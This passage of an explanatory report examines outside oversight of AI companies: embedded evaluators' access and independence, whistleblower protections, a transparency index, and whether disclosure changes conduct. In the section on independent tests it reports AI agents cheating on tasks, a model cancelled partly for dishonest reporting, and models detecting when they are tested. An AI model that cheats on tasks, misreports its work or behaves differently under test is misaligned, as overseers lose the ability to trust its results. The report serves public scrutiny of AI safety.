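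Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit, because the public knows least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over OpenAI should at least see them. It hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

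Apollo Research will examine internal use and plans to publish a report that covers it. It can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which also let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alarm, and no record of it exists, OpenAI can keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it.

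METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies what happens inside a model as it trains. It will publish some of its findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it is not a full independent check.

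OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, and its published protocols include disclosure periods and a process for resolving disputes. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI needs a few weeks to repair. To prevent abuse, OpenAI could accept a fixed maximum delay, such as 60 days, and let evaluators announce that a finished report is awaiting publication.

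Critics told NPR that the arrangements fell well short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter too, because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

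The critics are right about the pledge, but OpenAI's terms are still clearly better than giving evaluators a few days with a finished model. Evaluators are also free to explain what they couldn't see, so readers can learn how their access was limited. If Apollo reported that it asked for 30 interviews and got 12, for example, readers could give its conclusions less weight.

#### How independent the evaluators are

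Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Ties like these might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

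Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. The risk of bad publicity gives METR some protection, but METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. The objection about staff also has some merit. METR's November assessment examined one question at one company, and it took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

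METR took no payment from Anthropic for that work, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that builds its reputation on privileged access still has a reason not to lose it. Charitable funding also may not support enough evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system for funding them exists. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may be slower than a non-profit to publish a finding that would alarm them.

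Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. A company that works with several evaluators should therefore publish the terms for each one. Otherwise, readers may give a consultant's brief review as much weight as a review by six people with company laptops.

### Employees as a check

Employees see more than any evaluator, and many will notice a problem before it appears in a report. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously or by name to a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, staff can take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect staff from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety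 concerns publicly.

If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. Each year it could publish the number of reports, how many it confirmed and how long the investigations took, without identifying anyone.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's treatment of its staff. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

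The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company needs to control who shares its secrets, and an employee can break a sensible rule for good reasons. But a company can also enforce a vague rule only against employees who cause trouble. To judge which happened, an outsider would need to know what the rule said before the dismissals, what the researchers shared, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. The Safety and Security Committee could ask an independent lawyer to examine those questions and publish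 the answers without the confidential details.

OpenAI announced its terms for evaluators five weeks later. Its list of approved employees clarifies who may talk to an outside evaluator, which could protect staff from a similar dispute. But an employee who isn't on the list may have to let the company know about a concern before discussing it in any depth, which is a lot to ask of someone who fears for their job.

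California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients. As companies rely more on evaluators, lawmakers could add those that have a formal agreement with the company.

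### The Transparency Index

Researchers can also compare what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular kind of information. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

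Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the models' effects. They were less secretive about risks and safeguards, but readers need information on use and effects to judge whether a safeguard works outside the laboratory. For example, a company could get credit for describing a filter against self-harm content while publishing nothing about how many of its users came to harm.

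The researchers changed both the indicators and the companies, so the drop from 58 to 40 doesn't show that the average company became 18 points more secretive. They added indicators on topics such as data collection and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A change in companies can lower the average by itself. If nine companies averaged 58 in both years and four new ones averaged 20, the overall average would fall to about 46.

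To compare the two years fairly, the researchers would have to score the same companies on the same indicators in both. Changing the indicators was still sensible, since an index limited to last year's practices would miss new ones. Future editions could keep perhaps 30 indicators fixed and publish a separate trend for them.

The latest edition appears to be from December 2025, before Anthropic's new risk reports, before evaluators worked inside companies and before SB 53 took effect. Any of these might have raised some scores.

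The index also measures only whether a company disclosed something, not whether its product is safe, so a company that reports a poor safeguard can outscore one that doesn't disclose a good one. SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks have a similar limit.

### Tests that don't rely on company reports

Some outsiders measure AI systems' behaviour directly. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the startup's own safety tests. One set of tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

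| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A company-wide score would not show product makers this difference, and a buyer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because Google publishes careful safety reports could find that it cheats far more than they expected.

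The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is useful because OpenAI cancelled its predecessor partly for dishonest reporting and never published that model's scores. Outsiders now have some independent evidence that the successor behaves better than its competitors in at least one respect. But the result measures cheating on tasks, not lying about it afterwards or exceeding permission, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI fixed the original faults.

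The tests have other limits. Models may detect that they are being tested, and companies can train them on scenarios like Gray Swan's once they know what the startup measures. Gray Swan can reduce the second problem by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly, which is another legitimate reason for secrecy. Gray Swan also cannot test models it has no access to, so when a company keeps a model to itself, the public still depends on that company and its chosen evaluators.

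### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The best evidence from AI comes from face recognition. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit that named IBM, Microsoft and Face++, whose systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did worst with darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

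The second audit also covered two companies that the first hadn't named. Amazon's system was wrong about 31 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's about 23 percent. The comparison suggests that publicity made a difference, since a general improvement in technology should have helped all five companies. Five companies are a small sample, though, and the audit measured one narrow fault that engineers could fix. Because outsiders published the numbers, the case supports independent testing more strongly than it supports companies' reports about themselves.

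The evidence is more limited for company reports. METR expected its criticism to lead to changes in Anthropic's February report, but a better report doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in August after finding problems. It might have looked less hard if it hadn't had to publish a rating, but nobody can observe what it would have done.

Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that this gave doctors and hospitals a reason to avoid very sick patients, who then fared worse. An AI company could similarly improve its published figures by choosing easier tests or by releasing its riskiest features under a product name that its report doesn't cover.

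A related objection is that disclosure rewards good writing. A large company can hire people to produce a polished 200-page report, while a company with twelve employees may have a safer product but a worse report. Busy readers may take length as a sign of care. The remedy is to judge companies on a few figures that are hard to embellish, such as a miss rate reported with the number of tests, and to let outsiders check them.

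Disclosure can also bring bad publicity to companies that look for faults and report them. When Anthropic revealed that its biological weapons filters had not run on its contractor platforms, The Next Web's headline was about the 133 million chats with the filters off. The headline was accurate and newsworthy, but a company that had the same fault and never looked for it would have avoided the coverage. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

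Readers can't judge a count of safety flaws without knowing how much testing produced it. Suppose company A spends 4,000 hours attacking its own safeguards and finds 8 serious flaws, while company B spends 200 hours and finds 2. If both publish only the number of flaws, B looks safer. If they also publish the hours, readers can see evidence that A tested carefully, and that it found one flaw every 500 hours while B found one every 100. A's safeguards are probably stronger, unless its testers were less skilled, and B probably has more flaws left to find.

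Kolt and colleagues suggest further ways to protect honest companies. Developers could share some incidents anonymously with each other, while governments would still know which company was responsible. The law could also shield companies from extra liability for reporting a problem, and penalise those that deliberately or negligently report falsely. This protection should cover the reporting but not the harm. If the chatbot company reports that its filter failed and someone died, the report shouldn't become a separate offence, but the family should still be able to sue over the death.
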